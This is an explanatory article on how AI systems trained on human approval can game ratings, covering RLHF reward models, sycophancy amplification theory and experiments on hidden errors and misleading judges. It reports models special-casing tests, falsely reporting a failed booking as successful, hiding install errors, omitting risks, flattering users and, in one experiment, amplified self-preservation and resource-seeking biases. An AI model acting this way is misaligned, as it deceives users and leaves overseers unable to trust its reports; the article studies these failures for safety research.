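# Reward hacking through human users: how AI trained on approval can learn to influence people, and how to detect it

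## How human approval becomes a reward, and how it can be gamed

In reward hacking through human users, an AI system trained on human approval raises its ratings by misleading, flattering or changing the people who give them, rather than by doing better work. If both approaches earn the same ratings, training reinforces them equally. The problem mostly concerns chat assistants, whose developers train them in part on what people say they like. It also arises in recommender systems, which choose posts or videos and learn from how people respond. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system trained on approval, clicks or watch time could do well by manipulating people, even if its designers never wanted that.

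### From ratings to a trained model

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Much of its behaviour as an assistant comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and training shifts it towards answers like the ones they judged well. The score an answer receives is called the reward, and the rule by which a system chooses its outputs is called the policy. In RLHF, the policy is the language model itself.

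In each round of training, the model receives a prompt and samples one or more answers. Sampling involves chance, so the same prompt can yield different answers. People, or a program standing in for them, score the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

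The program standing in for people is a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would score an answer. Developers need one because a training run calls for far more scores than people could supply. A common recipe starts from comparisons: someone sees two answers to one prompt, A and B, and picks the better. The reward model gives each answer a number, r(A) and r(B), and training fits those numbers to the formula

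P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives two answers the same score, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. If one answer scores a point higher, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is about 73%. Once fitted, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

Reward models can also be built from much cruder feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that a team at Meta built from a single button, which lets users of the Meta AI chatbot attach a heart to a message. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team collected a million examples, oversampling hearts to make up a tenth of the set, and trained a reward model to estimate how likely an answer was to earn a heart, given the conversation. They then used it to train a version of Meta's Llama model,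 which produced four candidate answers at a time and learned from the selected one. The training also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

An approval signal is any human judgement that reaches the reward in this way. It may be a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or just continued use of the product.

### Users and annotators

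Approval signals come from paid annotators, who rate outputs according to written guidelines, and from users, who rate answers to their own questions when they choose to. Han and colleagues argue for listening to users because annotators' priorities may differ from those of the people the product serves. Companies also have commercial reasons to use this feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that it costs the company nothing, tracks satisfaction and engagement, and could help the assistant adapt to each person.

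How easily a model can game approval depends on how much information it has about its judge. It usually has none about the annotator who will score an answer, so training can only pick up tricks that work on annotators on average. But when the judge is a user, the conversation so far and any stored memory of earlier ones may show the user's age, job, politics and mood, and whether they take advice without question. The model can therefore fit its answer, and any trick in it, to the person asking. Williams and colleagues point out that annotators are an exception when they hold the conversations themselves, because they then reveal information about themselves just as users do.

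Users also tend to give feedback on an answer when they read it, which may be well before they find out whether it was any good.

### What the reward stands for

A rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that developers care about and cannot measure directly. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation in the same way that passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) stands in for working code; both examples come from Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the gap down as two rewards for one situation. If S is the state of the world at time t, then

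observed reward = R(S; Θₜ)
intended reward = R(S; Θ*)

where Θₜ stands for the scoring rule actually in force at that moment and Θ* for the one the designers had in mind. Training only ever uses the observed reward. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the observed reward while lowering the intended one. A 2025 essay, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, has nearly the same definition: good performance on the proxy and poor performance on the goal. The US standards agency NIST words it more loosely, as unintended solutions that earn a high reward, which would also take in a harmless shortcut.

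The essay describes a clear software case in which Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to speed up a script for a particular machine. The model made the script seven times faster, then tried further changes that broke some of the tests. It passed them by writing the expected values into the code. Programmers call this special-casing, and the resulting program fails on whatever the tests don't cover.

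In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a trained model's flight-booking tool returned an error, but the model reported a successful booking. The simulated user could not see the error and gave positive feedback. A real traveller would eventually find out, but only after the positive feedback had gone into the training data.

The two cases have the same structure but leave different evidence. Any reviewer can read the special-cased values in the code. In the booking case, the test is the user's belief, and the answer being evaluated produced that belief. The remedies also differ, because a developer can write a harder unit test but can't redesign how a user judges an answer.

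Partly for this reason, far more is known about how often the software kind occurs. *Progress Report* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, covers March to June 2026. It found cheating in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated so often that METR could not reliably estimate how long a task it could handle. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how the cheating was counted.

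It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more, because the benchmarks that Rogero reviews give conflicting results. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (December 2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. These figures can't be used to estimate how often models game approval through users, because an agent that doesn't tamper with tests may still get its good ratings from what it tells people.

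### The path from an answer to a reward

Between an assistant's output and its reward stands a person, and the influence runs through that person in steps:

output → what the person sees → what the person believes and wants → what the person reports → reward

Everitt and colleagues have a test for which parts of such a chain an agent could have a reason to influence. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event (a reason to treat it as a means) if the agent can cause the event and the event raises the observed reward. In a causal diagram, only things on a path from the agent's action to its reward can meet both conditions, and everything in the chain above is on that path.

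Approval depends first on what the person sees. In an early example that Rogero retells, a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball but instead hovered in front of it, which looked like a grasp to the human observer. The hidden booking error similarly doesn't reduce approval if the person doesn't see it.

A system can change a person's beliefs without showing them anything false. Williams and colleagues trained a model with simulated users who were unsure about taking a risk, such as trying a first cigarette, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. A system can also change what people want, though usually more slowly. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender that steers people into a long video series, which they keep watching after losing interest because of the time they have already spent. *REALab* (2020), which describes a framework for testing this kind of problem, makes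 the general point that people influenced by a system may approve of actions they would not have endorsed beforehand. It treats every feedback mechanism as open to such influence.

The approval people report can change without any change in what they believe or want. For example, people tend to press Meta's heart button as a conversation ends, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. After the heaviest training on hearts, "bye" appeared in 2.8% of the model's responses, against 0.72% without that training, and the model sometimes said goodbye to people who had shown no sign of leaving. This hack deceived nobody, but it shows that the model had learned when people press the button.

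The last step, from report to reward, depends on the reward model, which makes mistakes of its own. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals. Exploiting such errors is ordinary reward hacking, because a policy can do it without influencing anyone. In practice, it is easy to mistake for hacking through human users, since both produce high scores for bad answers.

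Everitt and colleagues stress that a system can have an instrumental goal only if the diagram contains the corresponding path, and that finding such a path doesn't prove the system has the goal. Carroll and colleagues add that how much a system stands to gain by influencing people depends on how easily it can do so.

### Three ways to tamper

Everitt and colleagues work through the possibilities in a toy grid world where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. The agent can go wrong in three ways.

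An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, which is often called wireheading. In a grid world, two tiles set whether diamonds and rocks count as plus one or minus one. An agent that maximises observed reward does best by setting both to plus one and then collecting everything.

The agent can tamper with the feedback that trains its reward function. The grid also contains a user, and the reward function at first mistakenly rewards the agent for rocks. The user corrects the function when the agent meets them, so an agent that walks around the user keeps the mistaken function.

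The agent can also tamper with the function's inputs. In another version, the reward depends on what a camera shows, and the agent can add fake diamonds to the view, like pictures taped to the lens.

Everitt and colleagues group the first two as reward function tampering. A later survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), lists all three separately and describes feedback tampering as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. An assistant that influences its raters fits most obviously under feedback tampering, but the label depends on what counts as the reward function. If a person's ratings go straight into training, without a reward model, the person is effectively the reward function. Hiding a failed booking from them then tampers with the function's inputs, while changing what they want tampers with the function itself.

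Everitt and colleagues mostly analyze future, more capable agents, but they also mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already affect their users' emotional state in ways that produce more "likes". If that is true, and the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content, then reward tampering is already happening.

### Why no intent is needed

Training can produce an assistant that deceives its raters without the assistant reasoning about what they like. Carroll and colleagues distinguish between incentive and intent. An incentive exists for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward during training. Intent also requires reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective.

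Williams and colleagues began with a small Llama model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all their test situations. In most runs, each round drew 160 conversations per environment and kept the ten that users rated highest as examples to imitate, with the lowest-rated as examples to avoid. Suppose the model happens to report a failed booking as a success in 2 of the 160 conversations, and users rate those two highest. A behaviour that made up about 1% of the conversations now makes up 20% of the examples to imitate, and the next round starts from a model more inclined to it. None of these steps requires the model to represent the user as someone to fool. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although random variation in the model's answers was the only source of new behaviour. A different training algorithm gave similar results, and Williams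 and colleagues attribute the problem to the imperfect feedback.

The same process can spread odd habits as well as lies. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's explanation, which Rogero summarises, a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained with it mentioned them more often, and their outputs then went into further training.

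This does not show that current systems lack intent. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code while showing awareness that users would not want it, and that disavowed cheating when asked. But finding no plan in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that the model earned its approval honestly.

### Overlapping names

Williams and colleagues use "feedback gaming" for reward hacking in which the score rises because the output misled, flattered or changed the person giving feedback. They keep an older term from Everitt and colleagues, "feedback tampering", for deeper and more lasting changes, such as a shift in someone's values. One can describe much the same behaviour as exploiting a person's judgement or as altering it, so it is simplest to use feedback gaming for both and tampering only where the change lasts. Sycophancy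 is a narrower term for agreeing with or praising a user against the evidence or the user's interest, the fault for which OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It counts as feedback gaming when training on approval produced it. But a model can also pick up flattery from the human writing it first learned to predict, and in 2024 Williams and colleagues thought it unclear how much of the sycophancy in language models came from each source.

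## How training on approval amplifies agreement and flattery

Researchers measured sycophancy before they could explain it. In 2022, Perez and colleagues showed that chat models tend to echo users' stated political and philosophical views. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer.

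"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 comparisons by crowdworkers to see whether human judgements were responsible for sycophancy. Other things being equal, crowdworkers were somewhat more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. But no single feature changed the probability that they would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points, and they also favoured truthful answers. Optimising answers more strongly against the reward model used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

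Those results don't explain how a slight preference among raters could turn into a marked habit in the model, or why the same training sometimes has the opposite effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives both from one formula. The paper treats the simplest case, in which a model gives a single answer to a prompt and receives a score for it.

### Reweighting the base model

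RLHF usually balances two aims. The trained policy should earn a high reward, and it should stay close to the base model, meaning the model as it stood before this stage. Developers measure the distance between the two with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base model

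Here β is the strength of optimisation. A small β keeps the policy near the base model, and a large β lets it chase reward. The policy that does best on this objective has a known form:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

where x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In this idealised picture, training invents no new answers. It takes each answer the base model might give and multiplies its probability by a weight, e^(βr), that grows with the reward.

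Now pick a behaviour and let g be 1 for answers that show it and 0 for the rest. Shapira and colleagues' first theorem gives the change in how often it occurs:

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the base model's own answers, is positive when answers with the behaviour tend to carry larger weights. So agreement with a false belief grows exactly when the base model's agreeing answers carry more weight, on average, than its correcting ones. If p is the share of base-model answers that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the theorem becomes

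change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

Suppose a user thinks that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and the base model agrees 30% of the time. Agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0. At β = 1, an agreeing answer has a weight of e, about 2.72, and a correcting answer has a weight of 1. Z is then 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1, or about 1.52. Agreeing answers contribute 0.82 of this, so agreement rises to 54%. If the rewards stay the same but optimisation is stronger, at β = 3, an agreeing answer has a weight of about 20 and agreement rises to 90%.

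The starting point matters too, because the factor p(1 − p) is largest at one half and shrinks towards zero at either end. With the same rewards as before:

| Agreement in the base model | After training at β = 1 | After training at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 90% |
| 5% | 13% | 51% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |

Training barely changes how often a model agrees with the false belief if it almost never did so before. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect little amplification where the base model is confident of the facts whatever the user thinks. But training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor in every row, so enough optimisation will eventually make a rare answer common. Repeated rounds also add up. If the reward stays fixed, three rounds at β = 1, each anchored to the model from the round before, are equivalent to one round at β = 3. This helps explain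 how false booking reports could spread within a few rounds in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula simplifies to

change in agreement ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting)

The last bracket is the mean reward gap. Its sign determines whether light optimisation increases agreement, which it does if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. In the example, setting β = 0.1 raises agreement by about two percentage points.

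Under heavy optimisation, averages can mislead because the highest scores dominate. Suppose agreement always earns 1, while one correction in ten earns 3 and the other nine earn 0. The average correction earns 0.3, so the mean gap favours agreement, and at β = 0.5 agreement rises from 30% to 34%. At β = 2 it falls from 30% to 7%, because the few corrections that earn 3 get much more weight. Likewise, a few flattering answers that score unusually well can outweigh many decent corrections.

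Developers can also apply a reward model without any further training, by sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For this method, called best-of-N, the theorem is

change in average g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. As N grows, only answers near the top of the ranking count. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, the user gets a correction only when all N samples happen to be corrections. Agreement therefore rises from 30% to 76% with four samples and 94% with eight.

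### How raters' preferences become a reward gap

The formula in the previous section converts a difference in reward into a chance of being preferred, and it can also be used in reverse. If raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 73% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices will score the agreeing answer one point higher, as in the worked example.

Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias on pairs of answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. For each pair, they take the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, log(P / (1 − P)), and then average over pairs. With unlimited data, and raters whose choices fit the formula relating rewards to preferences, this average equals the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers. If the choices fit only roughly, the bias guarantees a gap in favour of agreement only when it exceeds a margin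 set by the size of the error.

Even a slight bias among raters can greatly increase agreement. If raters favour agreement 55% of the time, the reward gap is only 0.2, which raises agreement from 30% to 34% at β = 1 and to 76% at β = 10. Sharma and colleagues found a bias of roughly this size in the crowdworkers' choices.

Counting which side wins more often can mislead, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided defeats. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that it wins once in 10,000 comparisons, agreement wins 63% of all comparisons. The average log-odds are still negative, so light optimisation makes the model agree less.

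This bias favours whatever view the user holds, so it can reward opposite answers to people on opposite sides of an issue. Balancing a dataset between the two sides does not remove it. Shapira and colleagues suggest two sources. Raters may like answers that feel supportive even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct. The second source should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with user feedback. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that user feedback produces more sycophantic models than ratings by independent annotators, but they did not test this.

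In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used an AI grader to score how far each answer in three public datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved validation. In the crowdworker data that Sharma and colleagues had studied, the winning answer was the more validating one in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from annotators in five countries.

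Much of this preference was harmless because it appeared when the user was right. The datasets differed on false moral or interpersonal claims, where Chatbot Arena's voters favoured validation by 23.4 points and the crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. This fits the conjecture, since Chatbot Arena's voters mostly judge answers to their own questions. But the datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and participants, any of which could produce the same pattern.

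### How often the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common a reward gap in favour of agreement is, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In some prompts the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given. For each prompt they had a model generate 128 answers, telling it to support the user's position in half of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other half. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all the answers.

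The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. It was slightly higher for challenges than for suggestions.

They then tested whether the gap predicts how optimisation changes a model's behaviour. Using a different language model, they applied best-of-N separately to the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and to those where it favoured correction. As N increased, the model agreed with users' mistakes more often on the first set and less often on the second. A single reward model can therefore increase sycophancy on some prompts and reduce it on others, which would account for the mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. Shapira and colleagues also compared this model with a version trained further by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO version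 was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts, even though correction had the higher average reward on most of them. The mean gap predicts the direction of change only under light optimisation, and the size of each prompt's shift matters as well as its sign.

The instructions may have changed more than agreement, which would weaken the measurement. A model told to support the user probably also writes more warmly and hedges less, so a reward model may be scoring the tone rather than the agreement.

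Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided part of this problem by testing each reward model only on questions where it already gave the correct option its highest score. They tested five models, including the top one on a standard ranking. When they added a wrong answer suggested by the user, the models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The newer models did better than the oldest, but one recent model still favoured the user's wrong answer 58% of the time.

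The bias can also come from an AI judge. Many developers have one model grade another against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The one for social harmony favoured answers that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

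Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on each rubric and, for comparison, on a rubric for the opposite value. After 10 training steps, models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposite ones. The difference was 1.7 points after 500 steps and just under 3 after 1,000. It grew with optimisation, as the theory predicts, but it was modest. The researchers had also picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Among values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

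### Agreement that was there already

The covariance formula gives the change from the base model but not how sycophantic the base model already was, which matters a great deal. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers published a checkpoint from each stage of training. Before preference training, such models go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example conversations. Yang and colleagues tested every checkpoint for three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer under pressure, adopting the user's opinions, and validating people who ask for personal advice.

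By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. On the opinion test, SmolLM3 sided with the user 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training. OLMo 3 rose from 79.6% to 81.8%, then to 93.5% in a final training stage that rewards verifiably correct answers and involves no human approval.

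So a model can become sycophantic without learning it from approval, and approval was probably not the main cause in these three models. The results are compatible with the theorem, which predicts little change in agreement when it is already near 100%, and change in either direction when the reward gap varies. Sycophancy in a finished assistant is therefore poor evidence that ratings caused it, unless someone also tested the model before it was trained on them. None of the three models is a commercial assistant tuned on its own users' feedback, and the reward gap could be larger in one that is.

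### Penalising agreement

If the reward gap causes the drift, a developer could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues propose a corrected reward for prompts that contain a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. They look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF result without agreeing more often than the base model did. There is exactly one such policy, and it corresponds to the penalty

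λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)}

In the muscle example this gives λ = 1, which cancels the reward for agreeing and keeps agreement at 30% no matter how strong the optimisation is. If answers that correct the user already carry more weight, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual. Because a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single λ, which prevents agreement from increasing on average.

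They have not tried the penalty in training. It aims only to hold agreement at the base model's level, which Yang and colleagues' results suggest can be high. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because an answer may agree implicitly through what it leaves out. A policy trained against a flawed detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The developer also needs a way to tell which prompts contain false beliefs, which is hard because doing so reliably would already solve much of the problem.

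The general approach has some experimental support. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe (a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity) to detect signs of sycophancy inside the reward model. Subtracting the probe's output from the reward reduced sycophancy in several open models.

Fein and colleagues had less success with a related method, in which they found and removed a direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponded to agreement with the user. The method worked for simpler biases, such as a preference for long or confident answers. For agreement, they could not reduce support for users' wrong answers without also reducing support for their right ones or causing some other problem. A third approach replaces the reward. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proves that,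 under a scoring rule called Bayesian Truth Serum, sycophantic answers score lower on average than honest ones, provided the group of answers is large enough and the other answers in it are honest.

### Biases that travel with quality

In the cases so far, the reward favoured agreement because raters or rubrics did. A behaviour can also spread when raters have no preference for it, as long as it tends to appear in answers they like for other reasons, because the covariance formula includes any association between a behaviour and a high score, whatever its cause.

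Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, study a case in which the model itself creates that link. In RLHF, people usually compare answers from the model being trained, so the model's habits shape the preference data it then learns from. Each comparison records which answer was preferred, but not why. If the better answers also share some quirk, the reward model may learn to reward the quirk.

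To show the effect, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, to answer prompts containing "can you" in one of two ways, with about equal probability. Its answers were either accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI", or unhelpful or harmful and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a training pair. In 41% of pairs, only the best answer kept mentioning "AI", while in 0.1% only the worst did. This imbalance did not come from a preference for the word, since GPT-4.1 chose the answer without "AI" 79% of the time when two answers had similar content. Twenty human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%.

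Training on these preferences with either PPO or DPO raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%. DPO learns directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Best-of-N selection with 16 samples raised the share from 20% to 60%.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with nine other biases, and all of them increased:

- propaganda for sexism, populism or militarism
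- promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike
- pursuit by the model of its own continued operation, of more resources, or of better reasoning abilities

Further tests showed that the increase did not require the trigger phrase. When the model linked quality and quirk on all prompts, best-of-16 raised the share of answers with the quirk from 45% to 97%. The increase did depend on the link between the two. If answers with the quirk were only slightly better, their share still rose from 11% to 33%, but if they were no better, it did not rise.

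Four outside reward models scored answers lower for mentioning "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. They still amplified the quirk, because the answers containing it were the best available. When Hahm and colleagues used the preference data to train ordinary models that lacked the rigged model's link, the quirk rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in another. Mixing the tainted pairs into normal preference data brought back the effect under best-of-N, even when they made up only 5% of the total.

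The remedies they tried all cost quality. Hahm and colleagues measured quality by how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, with ties counting as half:

| Reward model used with PPO | Highest share of answers with the quirk | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM, which tries to discard information irrelevant to preferences | 59% | 64% |
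| RRM, which adds mismatched answers to break accidental links | 67% | 70% |
| WARM, which averages several reward models | 100% | over 90% |

Another remedy was to retrain the reward model repeatedly on answers from the latest policy. By the fifth round this had largely suppressed the quirk, because both answers in most new pairs contained it and the pairs no longer trained the reward model to favour it. Quality also improved more slowly in that round. Because of how the model was built, nearly all its good answers had the quirk, so a reward that suppressed the quirk also suppressed good answers.

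Hahm and colleagues suggest looking for tampering by checking whether a model's answers to a prompt form two distinct clusters, with the bias in the higher-scoring one. This check flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the rigged model and two for a normal one, but more than half of those 50 did not contain the trigger.

Raters in these experiments chose the more helpful answer, but the model learned the wrong behavior from their choices. Alignment tampering differs from feedback gaming in that it did not require fooling the raters.

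Hahm and colleagues engineered their links between quality and bias and made the contrast in quality extreme, so it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. Agreement could plausibly become linked to quality, because users are often right, and when they are, the better answer usually agrees with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreeing earns reward.

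## How a model can gain approval by hiding what people cannot check

Raters in the experiments on agreement could usually read everything they were judging. When an assistant installs software, searches the web or edits a large program, most of its work is hidden from the user, who may see a short summary or a log too long to read. This is called partial observability, which means that the person judging sees only part of what the system did or what resulted from it. That person scores what appears to have happened, so a model can earn approval by making the work look better without improving it.

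### True value and apparent value

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards in this situation. In their model, an agent works for a user who sees only a record of the work, such as a log file. The user forms a belief about what the agent did and tends to prefer the record that suggests the better outcome. Let G be the true value of a piece of work and G_obs the value the user expects after seeing the record. The user can err in either direction:

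overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Averaging over everything a policy does gives its true value, J, and its apparent value, J_obs. The difference between them comes entirely from the user's errors:

J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻

RLHF learns from the user's choices, so it selects the policy with the highest J_obs. Lang and colleagues compare that policy with the one that has the highest J, and define two ways for it to go wrong:

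- **Deceptive inflation:** its average overestimation error is larger than the best policy's, and its apparent value is higher. It looks better than it is.
- **Overjustification:** its average underestimation error is smaller than the best policy's, and its true value is lower. It pays a real cost to make a good impression.

Overjustification is the less intuitive of the two, because the user ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work. The supervisor learns more about it, but the student and supervisor have no time left to plan the next steps.

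Their main theorem follows from the equation above. Suppose RLHF picks a policy that looks better than the best policy but is worth less. Its J_obs is higher than the best policy's and its J is lower, so either its overestimation error is higher or its underestimation error is lower. In the first case the policy shows deceptive inflation, and in the second, overjustification. Any policy that RLHF wrongly prefers therefore shows at least one of them, provided the same events always produce the same record.

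### A hidden error and a needless log

The paper illustrates this with two toy numerical examples. In one, an agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for programming its chips. The attempt succeeds half the time, adding 10 points if it works and subtracting 5 if it fails. The agent can also run the command with error messages switched off, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 points because the user would rather know about it. When the log mentions only the drivers, the user thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried to install CUDA.

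With normal logging, the agent earns 11 points half the time and −4 the other half, an average of 3.5. The user sees everything, so the apparent value is also 3.5. With errors hidden, the agent earns 11 or −5, an average of 3.0. But a user who sees a silent log thinks a hidden failure (−5) and no attempt (1) are equally likely, and so values it at −2. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5, the average of 11 and −2, and RLHF selects it. In this example, RLHF stops favoring hiding only if the user, on seeing a silent log, is more than 83% sure that the agent has concealed a failure.

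A suspicious user creates a different problem. In the other example, an agent has installed the programming language Python, worth 1 point, and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. This succeeds half the time, adding 5 points, and otherwise subtracts 1. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can instead produce a long log that proves success, but the clutter costs the user a point. The best choice depends on what the user makes of silence:

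| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value if the user thinks silence means success 10% of the time | Apparent value if the user thinks so 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy with the default log | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Installs NumPy with the long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The wary user teaches the agent to produce the long log. The agent loses half a point by doing this but removes an underestimate of 2.25, so it is overjustification. With the trusting user, the agent learns to skip the work, because the user assumes that silence means success.

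The user in these examples doesn't know the agent's policy. A user who knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge the agent correctly on average. The examples also leave out false reports, because they assume the record depends only on what happened. An assistant that writes its own report, as in the simulated flight booking, can also say things that are false.

Developers could in principle correct for what the user can't see. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact description of their simulated user's beliefs, which no developer has for a real user, it found the best policy in three of four test cases. It failed in the CUDA example above, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the algorithm can't learn from the user's choices which of the two they would prefer.

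### Timed judges and wrong answers

The theory predicts which policy RLHF should prefer, but not whether real training will find that policy or whether it will fool real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested both on two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model chose between two answers to a question about the passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, a program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, of which there were about 34 on average.

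Wen and colleagues used PPO to train models of about 7 billion parameters against stand-ins for human judgement. For QuALITY, they used two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. For APPS, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, human evaluators had relied on simple tests they wrote themselves, an average of 2.4 per program.

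Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it changed the verdicts considerably:

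| Training reward | Rise in outputs judged correct | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
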